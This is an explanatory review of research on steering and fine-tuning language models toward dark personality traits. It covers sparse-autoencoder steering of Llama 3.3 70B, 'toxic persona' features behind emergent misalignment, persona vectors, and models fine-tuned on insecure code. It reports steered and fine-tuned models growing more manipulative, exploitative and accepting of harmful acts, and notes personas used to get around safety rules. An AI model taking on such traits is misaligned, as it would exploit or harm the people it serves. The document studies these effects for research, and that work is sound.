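In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate program that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to become active for a particular topic, tone or idea.

Berg and Lulla identified dark features by having the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements twice, once as a manipulative and entitled character and once as a kind, ethical one. They chose three features that best separated the two sets of responses. These features are labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". In the main experiment, they strengthened all three without using a persona prompt.

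They compared this with weakening the same features, strengthening three other features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", and using an ordinary prompt describing a "deeply Machiavellian person". The table gives scores from 1 (least dark) to 5 (darkest) on the Short Dark Triad and on 12 everyday scenarios, followed by the share of harmful acts the model accepted.

| Condition | Dark Triad | Scenarios | Congruent | Incongruent |
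|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features strengthened | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Dark features weakened | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Strengthening the model's dark features made it more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both rose from 2 to 4). It also became more vindictive after a public insult. It grew more callous but kept most of its ability to recognise what others feel, a combination that psychologists also find in people with dark traits.

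Deception did not change. The model still refused to let a colleague take the blame in its place or to hide a defect from a car buyer, and its answers in a lying game stayed the same. Berg and Lulla infer that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms, and suggest that safety training may have protected the model against deception in particular.

The lying game probably can't detect deception in this model. With the Machiavellian prompt, the model averaged 4.83 across 12 scenarios, a total of 58 out of 60, so it must have scored at least 3 on each of the two deception scenarios. It was therefore much more willing to deceive in those scenarios than the unchanged model, yet its answers in the game were exactly the same. When Berg and Lulla swapped the game's two options, the model kept giving the same numbered answer, which suggests a habit of recommending the second option.

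So only two scenarios remain as evidence that steering leaves deception unchanged. Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuned models did lie more in a similar game, but the published average doesn't show whether Llama was among the models that changed.

The effect on the dilemmas was narrow too. Berg and Lulla found that five of the ten pairs never changed:

- killing someone in the past to prevent their crimes
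- swerving a car into pedestrians
- harsh interrogation
- drugs with lethal side effects
- testing on animals

The unchanged model already accepted the act in two other pairs, on abortion and on shooting someone at a border. The whole rise from 20 to about 50 percent therefore came from three pairs: exploiting a child, smothering a baby to escape soldiers or capture, and hiding something from a partner. Berg and Lulla note that the harmful act in these three benefits the person who decides. With so few examples, it is hard to know whether that is why the model's answers changed.

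Weakening the dark features also roughly doubled the model's acceptance of harm, when it should have made the model kinder. Changing these activations in either direction may be enough to change the answers to some dilemmas, whatever the features represent. Steering the features found by label raised acceptance of harm about as much as steering the other three did. This conflicts with Berg and Lulla's view that these features change only how the model describes itself, which they base on its unchanged answers to the everyday scenarios.

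### One villain with several parts

Berg and Lulla also strengthened each dark feature alone. The manipulation feature mostly affected exploitation, and disregard for expectations mainly made the model more emphatic about harm it already accepted. The feature for acting without consequences had the broadest effect, affecting aggression and callousness as well. Berg and Lulla conclude that antisocial tendencies in Llama have separable components.

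Individually, the features raised the score on the scenarios by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, a total of 0.85, but together they raised it by only 0.77. This contradicts the paper, which also claims that the features reinforce one another because their combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate ones.

The components can be separable even though prompted narcissists and sadists give the same answers, because the components are not the dark traits themselves. Berg and Lulla found all three features by contrasting one blended dark character with one good character, so their method could reveal the components of a dark character but not what distinguishes one kind from another. A model could have separate features for manipulation and rule-breaking and still activate both whenever a prompt mentions any dark trait.

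The Machiavellian prompt shows this happening in the same model, since it also produced high scores for narcissism and psychopathy. The Dark Triad score of 4.66 is the average of three subscales with a maximum of 5, so none of them was below about 4. To look for separate traits, researchers would need to contrast a narcissist with a psychopath directly, then test whether strengthening the resulting features produces different choices.

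*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also supports the idea that different features control different kinds of bad behaviour. A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers identified ten features in GPT-4o that controlled this effect. One, which they call the "toxic persona", led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

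The toxic persona feature activates strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona to get around its safety rules. Strengthening the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so the model can produce a caricature without being asked to play anyone. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice had about the same effect with or without safety training, which is further evidence that safety training does not cause the exaggerated characters.

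In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models by searching a million web documents for related text. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits the view that models learn dark characters from fiction and other writing about bad people. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the harmful models also had weaker activity in other features, and that restoring some of these improved their behaviour. A dark character may therefore depend partly on losing the usual assistant's habits.

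Researchers at Anthropic took a simpler approach in 2025 with persona vectors, which represent a trait as a single direction in a model's activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the vector is the average of the activations when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't. If h is the current activation, v is the vector and α is the chosen strength, steering replaces h with:

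h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also measure how far the activations lie along v to see whether the trait is emerging. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along these vectors changes behaviour, but having a separate vector for each trait doesn't mean the traits are independent. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them half a unit along the second.

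Studies disagree about how much ordinary personality traits overlap in this way. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found related directions for traits such as agreeableness and openness, and forcing the directions apart made steering much less effective. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly independent directions for the Big Five, though how well they worked for steering depended strongly on context. Neither result settles how much the dark traits overlap in models. In people, the dark traits overlap more than the Big Five do.

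### How much of the problem is the prompt

The comparison in Llama suggests that prompts cause some of the exaggeration. The Machiavellian prompt raised scores on the everyday scenarios almost to the maximum, while steering raised them to only 2.15. Fine-tuning also gave less extreme results than prompting, at least on the questionnaire. The models trained on all three sets averaged about 3.8 on the Short Dark Triad, compared with 4.66 for the prompted Llama, even though the training examples used only the most extreme answers.

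The comparison isn't quite fair to prompts, because Berg and Lulla asked for a "deeply" Machiavellian person and did not try a milder description. When they steered the model by strengthening five features instead of three, it failed to give a usable answer to nine of the 12 scenarios. A steered character may therefore look moderate because the model breaks down before the character can become more extreme.

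On the moral dilemmas, prompting did not make Llama's answers more extreme than steering did. Llama accepted about half of the incongruent harms under both methods, and it accepted slightly more of the congruent harms under steering than under prompting. So the exaggeration depends on the task as well as the method.

Fine-tuning can also make the characters a model plays more extreme and less consistent. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models to write insecure computer code, then had them answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time before the training and 73 percent afterwards, and its answers as any one person became less consistent. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48 percent, so the harmful content accounted for only part of the change.

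On a Big Five questionnaire, harmful training doubled GPT-4o's use of extreme ratings, while harmless training barely changed it. The effect was also much weaker when Costa and Vicente used gentler settings to train one of the four models and a smaller model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make characters this one-dimensional, but it doesn't guarantee subtler ones.

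Costa and Vicente also found that a trained villain can differ from a prompted one. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves, even though they gave harmful answers elsewhere. Results from prompted characters may therefore not apply to trained ones, or the reverse.

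When models are fine-tuned instead of prompted, the blurring of traits persists more than the exaggeration does. Fine-tuning on any one dark trait raised all three, even though the model was given no description that could have led it to confuse them. Fine-tuning may still reproduce the correlations between traits found in people more closely than prompting does. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found this, but it also notes that researchers don't agree on the best way to give a model a personality.

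The studies are hard to compare directly. Lulla and colleagues' experiment and the steering experiment both included Llama 3.3 70B and used ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas. But Lulla and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers and averaged the results across seven models, while in the steering experiment only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as acceptance. Jiao's and Wubuli's teams used other models, and their dilemmas can separate sensitivity to norms from readiness to act. To isolate the effect of prompting, researchers would have to prompt, fine-tune and steer the same model towards the same trait, then test all three versions on the full set of CNI dilemmas.
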